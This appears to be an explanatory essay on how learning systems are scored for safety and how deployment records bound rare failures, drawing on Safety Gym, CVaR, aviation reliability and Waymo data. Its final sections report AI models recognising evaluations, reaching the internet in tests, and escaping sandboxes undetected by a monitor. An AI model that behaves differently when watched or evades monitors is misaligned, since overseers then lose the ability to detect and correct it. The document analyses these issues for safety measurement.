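*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states that a robot can't leave by itself, and asks for help if the robot gets stuck in one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. But the paper's example of an irreversible state is an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table. A person can put the object back, so the mistake isn't a catastrophe, even though the robot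 can't undo it.

When nobody can undo a mistake, the learner has to recognize the trap beforehand. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests this without a mentor. A simulated agent, learning without resets, had to steer past an expanding region that pulled it in. At a setting of 0.25 on the benchmark's scale of irreversibility, agents became trapped at a rate of 0.63 without protection and zero with a check on whether actions were reversible. At 0.50, the check reduced the rate from 0.85 to 0.21. Favoring exploration that seemed relevant to the task helped much less, because promising routes often ran through the danger. Even with the check, agents completed the task only half the time at 0.25.

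Waiting for help can be dangerous if a disaster is already on its way. Every delay by the advisor then adds to the risk, so only an advisor who responds optimally would meet Kosoy's original conditions. A follow-up post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes the conditions for such emergencies.

In the post's example, averting the disaster takes the right sequence of n binary choices. The learner has a short list of candidate sequences. The advisor can recognize the right one but would need on the order of $2^n$ steps to find it alone. At each step, the disaster strikes with a probability of about $1/n^5$. For n = 30, an advisor searching alone is almost certain to be too late, while someone who knew the sequence would face a risk of about 1 in a million. Together, the learner and the advisor can check the candidates quickly, and the chance of disaster goes to zero as n grows. However,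 the proven bound on that chance falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. Leaving out constants, the bound is still 43% at n = 30 and doesn't reach 1% until n is 100 million.

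## How the criterion changes the algorithm

A mentor can stop a learner from causing its first disaster because the mentor knows something the learner doesn't. A task with three actions shows how much depends on such knowledge and how much on the criterion. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and action 2 always gives 0.6, and neither does any harm. Action 3 gives 0.7, but with probability 0.001 it also does harm of 1,000. If harm counts as negative reward, action 3 has an average reward of −0.3, so action 2 is best. The deployment lasts 10,000 episodes.

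### Three actions, five learners

Suppose a regret learner, which counts harm as lost reward, starts by trying each action 100 times. Action 3 has a 90.5% chance of doing no harm in those tries. If it does none, the learner values it at 0.7 and keeps choosing it until harm occurs, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. A harm at that point lowers the action's average reward to −0.3, so the learner switches to action 2. In a longer deployment, a learner whose first harm came after more than 10,000 tries would keep choosing action 3, because its average would still be above 0.6.

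Adjusting this learner for harms of up to 1,000 doesn't help. UCB1's uncertainty bonus has to grow in proportion to the range of outcomes, so it becomes about 1,000 times as large and outweighs the differences between the actions. The learner then chooses all three almost equally often for the whole deployment, so the expected number of disasters is about 3.3 instead of one.

A budget learner keeps harm separate from reward. If its operator allows 0.002 harmful events per episode, action 3 is within budget and has the highest reward, so the learner always chooses it. The learner then has no regret against the best policy within the budget and no violations, weak or strong, but its expected number of disasters is 10. With a budget of 0.0005, the best permitted policy takes action 3 half the time, and the expected number is still five. To reduce it to 0.01, the operator would have to allow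 only one harmful event per million episodes.

The CVaR of action 3 at the worst 1% is −99.3, the average over a 0.1% chance of −999.3 and a 0.9% chance of 0.7. But until a learner knows about the harm, action 3 looks like a certain 0.7, and a CVaR learner picks it for at least as long as a regret learner would. The criterion matters once the harm has been seen. After one harm in 100,000 tries, the CVaR estimate would be −0.3, well below action 2, while the plain average would be 0.69. The two learners also choose differently if the harm is 50 instead of 1,000. Action 3 then averages 0.65, so a good regret learner returns to it permanently, but its CVaR is −4.3.

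A worst-case learner without a warning also starts with action 3 and stops using it after the first harm. With a warning, it never tries action 3 and earns 0.6 per episode from action 2. A stricter version uses only actions that its evidence indicates are safe. If it starts with action 1 and has no information linking action 1 to action 2, it stays with action 1 and forgoes 1,000 units of reward over the deployment, equal to the loss from one disaster.

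A mentor who knows about the harm can warn the learner by taking action 2 when the learner asks. The learner copies this without finding out what was wrong with action 3. But the mentor needs more than moderate experience, because someone who has used action 3 on 500 occasions has a 61% chance of never having seen it do harm, and might well recommend it.

The criterion therefore determines how a learner responds to a harm it knows about. A learner can protect the first victim only if it has knowledge from another source, and the designs differ greatly in how much of that knowledge they require.

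| Learner | Needs in advance | How it explores | What it gives up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | The range of rewards and harms | Tries anything that might still be best | Protection against a single large harm | Repeats a dangerous action until the harm occurs |
| Violation budget | A budget and, usually, how far below it some policy can stay | Treats unfamiliar actions as safe until the evidence rules them out | Reward that only policies over budget could earn | Uses up the budget, even if each unit is a disaster |
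| CVaR | The tail share α and the range of outcomes | Like the regret learner, but for longer | Average reward that comes with a bad tail | Misses a harm that hasn't happened yet and dilutes one much rarer than α |
| Worst case, learning from experience | A finite list of situations and actions | Picks the action with the best worst outcome so far | Any action with a bad possible outcome, however unlikely | Has to cause a disaster to learn of it |
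| Worst case, starting from safe actions | A safe action and a limit on how fast harm can change | Moves outward from actions it has certified | Better actions that it can't reach safely | Certifies a dangerous action if the limit is wrong |
| Mentor | A safe mentor and a measure of how alike two situations are | Asks instead of trying | The mentor's time | Copies the mentor's errors or doesn't notice that it should ask |

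Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, make a similar distinction between designs. Their learner keeps total violation low, but it must be given the margin by which some policy can stay below the budget, which a safe fallback controller can provide. Learners that aim for no violation in any round need a known safe action and, in the work the paper cites, a linear model of harm. Learning against an opponent requires further assumptions. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, design a learner for surroundings that react in the worst possible way, such as drivers who refuse to let a car merge. They assume that the system resets after every episode, that its behavior changes smoothly, and that the learner's model estimates its own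 uncertainty correctly.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Researchers had no standard tasks for comparing safe learners until OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulations in which a robot moves through a cluttered area to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each step in which the robot enters a danger zone or hits something it should avoid counts as one unit of harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran five algorithms on 18 of these tasks and scored each in three ways. The first two scores are the final policy's average reward and its average harm per 1,000-step episode, compared with a limit of 25. The third is the average harm per step throughout training, which they propose as a measure of "safety regret". They prefer it to a sum of violations because the same amount of harm usually means the same risk, whether or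 not it exceeds a limit.

The ranking of algorithms can depend on the score. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for harm to the standard training methods PPO and TRPO. On a scale where PPO without the penalty scores 1, TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy exceeded the limit by less (0.018 against 0.026), but PPO-Lagrangian did less harm over the whole of training (0.245 against 0.265). These gaps are small for three runs per task, so the experiment is better evidence that the ranking can change than that either algorithm is safer.

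A robot can score well and still cause a lot of harm. If it trains for 10 million steps and stays exactly at the limit, it has 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without a memory of past data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They also acknowledge that a run with violent swings can have the same harm rate as a steady one.

Later benchmarks changed the tasks more than the scores. *GUARD* (2023) also reports reward, harm and the harm rate. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues moved the simulation to graphics chips, which made training up to 200 times faster and let them do ten runs per task. They compared seven safe-learning methods on eight kinds of task and found that none was best on all of them. They call a policy safe if its harm, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. A policy with zero harm in 90% of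 episodes and a harm of 200 in the rest would average 20, and so count as safe.

### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, checked whether real policies look like that. They tested trained policies for 100 episodes each on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and computed the average harm in the worst 10%. In one task, a robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, and the limit is again 25:

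| Algorithm | Reward | Average harm | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO has the lowest average harm and is the only algorithm within the limit, but it ranks fourth on CVaR and last on reward. The other four are unsafe by both average harm and CVaR.

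An obvious remedy is to train on the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that setting a learner's penalty for harm by CVaR instead of average harm makes the penalty rise faster when harm is over the limit and fall more slowly when it is under. Tetteh and Fleming tried this and three other kinds of stronger constraint on the same task. All four failed, with reward dropping to almost nothing as the penalty grew while CVaR stayed above about 130.

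The results were much better for walking and running robots, where harm means exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the worst quarter of predicted harms, kept CVaR within the limit in every run on three of four such tasks. A version that penalized only average harm was just as safe in the two tasks where they tried it. In these experiments, safety depended more on the task than on the criterion.

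Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a learner can control the tail only if it can often produce episodes with both high reward and little harm. In one button-pressing task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the limit. Their explanation is plausible, but at least one algorithm kept CVaR within the limit on each speed-limit task, while none did on any navigation task. Some other difference between speed-limit and navigation tasks may therefore be responsible.

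How a task records harm also affects what CVaR can add. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a robot's speed at each step, which changes the reward the learner trains on. Speed can be slightly or dangerously too high, so CVaR can reflect how severe the worst steps are. In the paper's navigation tasks, however, each step is recorded only as safe (0) or unsafe (1). CVaR then equals the probability of an unsafe step divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. With α at 10%, limiting CVaR to 0.5 is the same as limiting that probability to 5%, which an ordinary budget could do.

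### Regret and violations in the same experiment

In November 2026, Pandit and colleagues scored three learners on regret and violations. Each learner had to bring a small simulated four-rotor drone to a height of one meter. Before each flight, the learner was given the drone's starting state and payload, then picked one of six controllers. Fast controllers follow the target more closely but overshoot it. The learners tried to minimize tracking error while keeping average overshoot within 1.75 centimeters.

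Averaged over ten runs, the new algorithm's strong regret after 200,000 flights was 57, compared with 94 for a primal-dual method and 88 for a method that keeps a running total of past violations. On this task and a second one, its strong violation was six to nine times lower than for the other two methods. The new algorithm uses only current estimates to set its penalty for harm, so safe flights in the past don't reduce the penalty for later violations.

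The older methods had lower regret at first because their penalty for exceeding the budget starts at zero, so they went over it early on. They took about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of their total violation on the drone task occurred in that period. An engineer who judged the methods by regret after a short trial could easily pick the wrong one.

The second task was to choose a building's thermostat schedule each day, trading energy use against discomfort. The new algorithm had the lowest regret only after about 7,000 days (19 years). It had far fewer violations, which may be a better reason for a building manager to use it.

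The conflict is clearest when Pandit and colleagues lower the new algorithm's cap on the penalty for harm until the penalty is too low to enforce the budget. In the building, the average loss from energy use fell to 0.057, below the 0.099 of the best policy within budget, but discomfort stayed near 29 units a day, almost three times the budget of 10. This version would rank first by regret and last by violation.

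Tuning can also build in a preference. Pandit and colleagues tuned all three methods to minimize the sum of regret and violation, which treats one unit of each as equally bad. Tuning for only one of them might have produced different settings and perhaps a different ranking of the methods.

Ganguly and colleagues compared their learner, which has a limit on harm, with an earlier version that optimizes only reward. They trained both against a simulated opponent that disturbed the system. In a task of keeping a pendulum upright, the reward-only version earned more reward but stayed over the harm limit throughout. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with the limit earned slightly more reward and stayed within the limit. Limiting harm therefore doesn't always reduce reward, though two toy tasks are too few to show how often it does.

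A learner can also score well on a measure that leaves out part of its experience. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, tested a learner that must work out from noisy images which features of a situation matter. The right sequence of actions earns a reward of 1, and a hazardous action does harm of 1. In the eight-step version, over five runs, CPO had the lowest violation, 102, but its best reward was 0.012. The new learner had a violation of 207 and a best reward of 0.692.

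The 0.692 figure is the average across runs of the highest reward each run reached at any point. The new learner's estimated regret was 15,382 over 15,552 episodes. Since the reward per episode is at most 1, its average reward can't have been much above 0.01, so it received almost no reward for most of the deployment. Liu and colleagues say they don't take these figures as confirmation of their theoretical growth rate.

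Their violation score is the weak one, and it omits some of the riskiest behavior. For every eight-step episode that counts, the version of the algorithm they analyze makes 16 more runs to gather data, each with a random action. They state that neither regret nor violation includes these runs. In the three-action task, a learner scored the same way could try action 3 hundreds of times and cause a disaster without any harm being counted.

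### The worst episode and the worst run

The main scores in Safety Gym, GUARD and CRAX do not include the worst single episode. Pandit et al. and Liu et al. score each policy's expected harm, which doesn't show the worst episode either. On the drone task, for example, a large overshoot with a heavy payload may not count as a violation if flights with lighter payloads overshoot less.

A few papers come closer. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its method stayed within a limit of 20 in every episode checked on two Safety Gym tasks. *SB-TRPO* reports the probability of safe behavior alongside reward, counting any harm as unsafe. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which was zero for its own method in two simulated tasks and high for two competing methods. These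 scores show whether a policy breaks a limit but not how much harm it causes when it does. Tetteh and Fleming plot individual episodes, so a reader can find the worst one in a graph, but their tables give only the average of the worst ten.

Adding the worst episode to every table would be of limited help, because the standard tasks contain nothing like action 3. By default, Safety Gym assigns a harm of 1 both to a step in which the robot touches a vase and to one in which it collides with a moving obstacle. Harm builds up over many steps, and no single step can cause a harm of 1,000. Even if a benchmark included such an action, a policy that always took it would have a 90.5% chance of completing 100 test episodes without harm.

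Benchmarks also average over seeds, the random starting points that make one training run differ from another. On two of Tetteh and Fleming's speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR was 18 and 15, below the limit of 25, but at least one of its three runs on each task exceeded the limit. On another task, OQ-SAC averaged 10.7, but one of its five runs reached 28.3.

Sometimes the average describes none of the runs. Three runs of SAC-Lagrangian on a hopping robot had an average CVaR of 97 and a standard deviation of 137. Since harm can't be negative, two runs must have had a CVaR near zero and the third must have had one near 290. A table of averages makes the algorithm look moderately unsafe, when two of the learners were very safe and one was very dangerous.

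Tetteh and Fleming therefore call an algorithm safe on a task only if every run stays within the limit. This is stricter than averaging, but how strict depends on the number of runs. An algorithm that exceeds the limit in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of passing with three runs and 35% with ten.

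## What a deployment record can show about rare failures

A log of clean episodes, like a few clean training runs, can't rule out rare failures. It can only put an upper bound on their frequency, and more episodes make that bound tighter.

### The rule of three

Suppose each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% upper bound, a statistician rules out every p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains solves

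$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. A thousand clean episodes leave failure rates of up to 0.3% plausible, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. One failure among those three million raises the bound to 1.6 in a million. Bringing it back down takes a total of 4.7 million episodes with no second failure.

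The rule applies to independent episodes, and a log may contain far fewer of those than it has lines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. The same partner built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the incidents are better evidence about that setup than about the chance of an incident in an unrelated test. Episodes without failures can be just as dependent. If episodes succeed or fail together in groups of 100, a million clean ones count as only 10,000 independent episodes, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000.

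### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when software took over functions that could bring down an aircraft. The requirement they quoted most often was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean test can add to confidence in such a system. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive the probability that a system with $t_0$ clean hours behind it will survive another t hours:

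$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%. The chance is 95% for only about the next 53 hours. Strong prior beliefs change these figures, but the answer then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must practically believe, before the test starts, that the system will run that long without failing.

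In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the test would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

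Testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together, because the parts may not fail independently. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail together. If they fail independently, this happens about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that it actually happens once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so an engineer could accept a figure that is a thousand times too optimistic. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Anyone who multiplies the failure rate of an AI model by that of its monitor also assumes that the two fail independently.

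Very long tests are practical for systems that make few decisions. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input per day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But the inputs must represent real use, and testers must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars now provide one of the largest public records of a deployed AI system. Through June 2026, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with an underlying average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction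 is between 85% and 99% if we treat the human rate as exact.

Deaths alone are too rare for a comparison. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is about the right order of magnitude for the United States, then by the rule of three a fleet would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. If the fleet were only 20% better, showing this would take more than 5 billion miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in deaths and doesn't report them as a separate category.

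Common outcomes take much less driving to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter.

### Estimating the four scores

Regret is hard to estimate even when failures are common, because the log contains only what the learner did, not what the comparator would have done. Off-policy estimation reuses the episodes in which the learner happened to act as the comparator would. If the log records the probability $\pi_t(a_t)$ with which the learner chose each action, and $\pi^\star(a_t)$ is the comparator's probability of choosing it, the comparator's average reward is approximately

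$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi^\star(a_t)}{\pi_t(a_t)}\,r_t.$$

Suppose the comparator always picks option B, and the learner picks B in 10% of episodes. Each of those episodes gets a weight of ten, and the others get a weight of zero. The estimate fails if the learner never picks B, so the 1.5% of random choices on Spotify's home page are useful for measurement as well as learning. The method is very noisy for long episodes, because it multiplies the ratios from each step. If the learner has a 50% chance of matching the comparator at each of ten steps, only one episode in 1,024 counts, with a weight of 1,024.

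A simpler method is a randomized holdout, in which the operator keeps a random share of users on a fixed policy and compares their average reward with that of the other users. With yes-or-no rewards and a holdout of 10,000 episodes, the comparison has a standard error of about 0.005 per episode. Over a million episodes, that becomes an error of about 5,000 in total regret, whereas a good bandit algorithm may have a regret of only a few hundred. The holdout also measures regret against the fixed policy, which may be much worse than the best one.

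Waymo can't use either method, because it compares its cars with a population of human drivers. It adjusts the human crash rates for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

Measuring cumulative violation requires no comparator, but it does require a way to detect harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect cheating by AI models and checked it against cases people had found by hand. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. If a monitor catches a share d of failures and detects none in n episodes, the true failure rate is below about 3/(dn) with 95% confidence. At d = 50%, showing that the rate is below one in a million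 takes six million episodes with no detected failures.

The detection rate has to be estimated too. Anthropic searched its logs for further cases of unintended internet access, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four gives a 95% lower bound of only 47% on the detection rate, since $0.47^4$ is about 0.05. The bound also assumes that unknown incidents resemble the known ones, which all came from the same partner's tests.

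CVaR at level α, the average over the worst share α, rests on only αn observations. With 1,000 episodes and α = 1%, that is ten. Take the policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm of 60 and no harm otherwise. Its true average harm is 0.06, and its true CVaR at 1% is 6. A log of 1,000 episodes could show any of the following:

| Harms of 60 in the log | Probability | Average harm | CVaR, worst 1% | Worst failure |
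|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.06 | 6 | 60 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.12 | 12 | 60 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.18 or more | 18 or more | 60 |

The estimate is exactly right in 37% of logs. Another 37% contain no harms, so the policy looks harmless. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of harms, so reducing it to about 20% takes 25 harms, or 25,000 episodes at a rate of one harm per 1,000.

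The largest harm in a deployment record tends to grow with the length of the record. If harms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of 1,000 averages 7.5 and the largest of a million averages 14.4. If one of two identical systems has run for ten times as many episodes as the other, the worst harm across both records has a 10/11 (91%) chance of being in the longer one, leaving ties aside. A fair comparison needs equal exposure, so an analyst can split the longer record into ten blocks as long as the shorter one and compare the average of their maxima with the shorter record's maximum.

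### When the system changes during the test

All these calculations assume that the policy stays the same. In a learner's log, strictly speaking, only the episodes since the last update describe the current policy. If the learner updates every 1,000 episodes, the bound on its current failure rate never falls below 0.3%, even after years without a failure. A version of Cursor Tab may handle 25 million requests, enough for a bound of about 1 in 8 million, but by then its developers are ready to replace it.

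An analyst who uses episodes from before an update has to assume something about what the update changed. Littlewood and Strigini considered this problem for software repairs. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

Suppose 1% of a learner's updates introduce a fault that causes a failure in one episode out of 1,000. The average risk of failure per episode just after an update is then at least 1 in 100,000, however clean the earlier record. To show that bad updates are rarer than 1%, an operator would need about 300 updates without a bad one, and would have to run each version for about 3,000 episodes to reveal such a fault. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development process by its past successes,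 which also applies to updates. If all n attempts so far have succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 good updates, the next one therefore has about a 1% chance of being bad.

Learning from failures makes a system safer, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, so making the system 3.6 times as reliable took nearly 12 times the total running time. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, and removing them leaves the rare ones. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A system that learns from its mistakes will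 probably also correct its common ones first, so its falling failure rate is weak evidence about its rarest and perhaps worst failures.

Pooling data from different software versions can help, as long as nobody takes the result as a measurement of the latest version. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting the data would leave too little for statistical analysis. Its roughly three serious crashes are enough to judge the service as a whole. But if the latest release had driven 30 million miles without a serious crash, its true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 0.1 per million miles, ten times the fleet's overall rate of 0.01. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to judge whether that version is safe.

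Testing only one version of a model can also miss failures that happened before that version existed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who saw only a model's final version couldn't have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger, so an analyst can fit a curve to the worst cases seen so far and extend it beyond the sample.

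Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to language models. A query may have a small chance of producing a harmful response even if it produced a safe one when tested. They measure this chance, p, for each query in a small test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

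Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance, so −ln p is about 8 and 4. A straight-line forecast halves −ln p again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives 13.5% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 37% for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once might well see no harmful response.

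Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

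Those tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would be harmful. That chance can be high even when each query carries very little risk. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

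The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model or if people use it in new ways that nobody tested. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the result sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which seems especially useful for a learning system, though each change to the model would make some of the earlier scores obsolete.

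### Searching for failures and counting near misses

Testers can also look for failures on purpose, by optimizing prompts until a model misbehaves or by putting a car into dangerous simulated situations. This finds rare failures much faster than waiting for them. But Jones and colleagues point out that testers may find failures too rare ever to occur in deployment, and may miss common ones if they look in the wrong place. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing, because its n tests aren't a random sample of deployment.

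Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study gives evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for the system to be in one. But it covers only crashes that human drivers have, and a driverless car may crash in ways that humans don't.

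Near misses are more common than accidents, so their rate is easier to measure. They can be used to estimate the accident rate if the ratio of near misses to accidents is known and stable. Waymo's page doesn't count near misses, but milder crashes can be used the same way to estimate serious ones. The estimate can be wrong if the ratio comes from human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark implies about 1,024 injury crashes and 58 serious ones, or 18 to 1. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones, or roughly 61 to 1. An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number.

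The mix of crashes is a likely reason. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Here the borrowed ratio made the system look worse than it was. It would make a system that rarely makes small mistakes but sometimes makes a very large one look better than it is. Learning can also change the ratio, particularly if developers train a system to avoid the near misses themselves.

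### Tests that the model recognizes

Because deployment reveals rare failures so slowly, developers rely on tests before release. The results carry over to deployment only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and a capable language model may be able to tell when it is. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that figure from its own transcripts, so the gap may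 partly reflect different tests.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the other 4% of runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. A million clean tests would then count as 40,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in a million to 75 in a million. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. But a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act differently, and one that has the same suspicion during real use may behave just as well there.

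Real use avoids artificial test scenarios, but the operator still has to detect the failures. In another UK AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions, not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so these undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Its safeguards were switched off and it was told to escape, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it would escape in normal use. But a log from such a monitor could show no escapes even after many had succeeded, and logging more episodes with the same monitor wouldn't correct this.

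## Which criterion fits which alignment threat

The failures a log misses matter more when a single failure can do more harm and when the system takes longer to correct. Christiano's definition of the low-stakes setting includes both factors. In this setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

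### When no single decision matters much

Christiano asks how close a learner can come to an aligned system, meaning one that does what the people responsible for it intend. His goal for the low-stakes setting is a total shortfall of order

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}.$$

Here ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, including through its later consequences, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. T is the number of episodes, each with one decision.

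Suppose we measure ρ as a share of everything at stake. If ρ is 10⁻⁷, k is 1,000 and T is a million, the bound is 0.1, ignoring constants, so the learner loses at most about a tenth of the total. If ρ is 10⁻³ instead, the bound is 1,000 times the total, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound of a tenth is no better than simple multiplication in this example, because a million decisions that each lose 10⁻⁷ lose a tenth in total. The bound improves on multiplication only when T is larger than k². Retraining after ten decisions instead of 1,000 would lower the bound to 0.001.

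The argument for the bound starts from a world in which every decision is aligned. Replace the first decision with the learner's and keep the later ones aligned, then replace the second, and so on. After T replacements all the decisions are the learner's, so the changes in value along the way add up to the whole shortfall:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^\star)-U_t(y_t)\big).$$

$U_t(y)$ is the expected value of making decision $y$ in episode $t$ if every later decision is aligned. The learner's decision is $y_t$, and the aligned decision is $y_t^\star$. Each term of the sum is at most ρ. The sum is ordinary regret, with the aligned system as the comparator.

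Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each batch of results in the direction that lowers its loss. If the loss is convex and the comparator is fixed, this method has regret of order ρ√T when k is 1. With slower feedback, a designer could rotate among k learners, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner then has regret of order ρ√(T/k), and their total regret is of order ρ√(kT), or about 0.003 in the first example.

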